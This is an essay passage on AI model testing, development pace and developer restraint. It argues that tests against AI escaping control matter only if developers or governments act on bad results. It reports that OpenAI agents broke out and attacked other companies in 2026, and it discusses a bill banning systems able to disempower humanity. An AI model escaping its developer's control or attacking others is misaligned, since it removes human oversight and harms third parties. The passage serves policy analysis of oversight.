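Pacing and testing depend on each other. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that developers take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators, who also need that time, confirm it. If progress has doubled in speed, as much of it now happens during a 30-day test as used to happen during a 60-day test, and a developer in a race will be more tempted to cut the test short. Anthropic's 14-day wait is short, but it could be useful because it gives testers a chance to examine a new model before it is used to help build the next one.

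A bad test result is useful only if someone acts on it. If the risk is hacking, a hospital can act by installing patches. If the risk is loss of control, the result's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether the developer or a government will hold back.

Suppose tests catch 80% of the models that would escape their developer's control, and developers hold back half of those they catch. Testing then prevents 40% of the escapes. Raising the detection rate to 90% would prevent another 5%, while persuading developers to hold back every model they catch would instead prevent another 40%. If no developer would hold back a model, testing would do very little against this danger, however good the tests were.

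The record of 2026 is somewhat better. OpenAI stopped training after its agents broke out, though they had already attacked other companies. Anthropic delayed its next model, although no incident had prompted it to, because it judged its alignment and security inadequate for that model. No law required either company to hold back, and both did so only briefly.

Laws that require restraint need tests too. The Sanders and Casar bill bans systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, so officials would have to recognise such a system, preferably before it was finished. They would need forecasts of what a planned model could do and tests at intervals during training. They would also need to decide in advance which test result would stop training and who would give the order. A developer can make both decisions now and publish them before its next training run.
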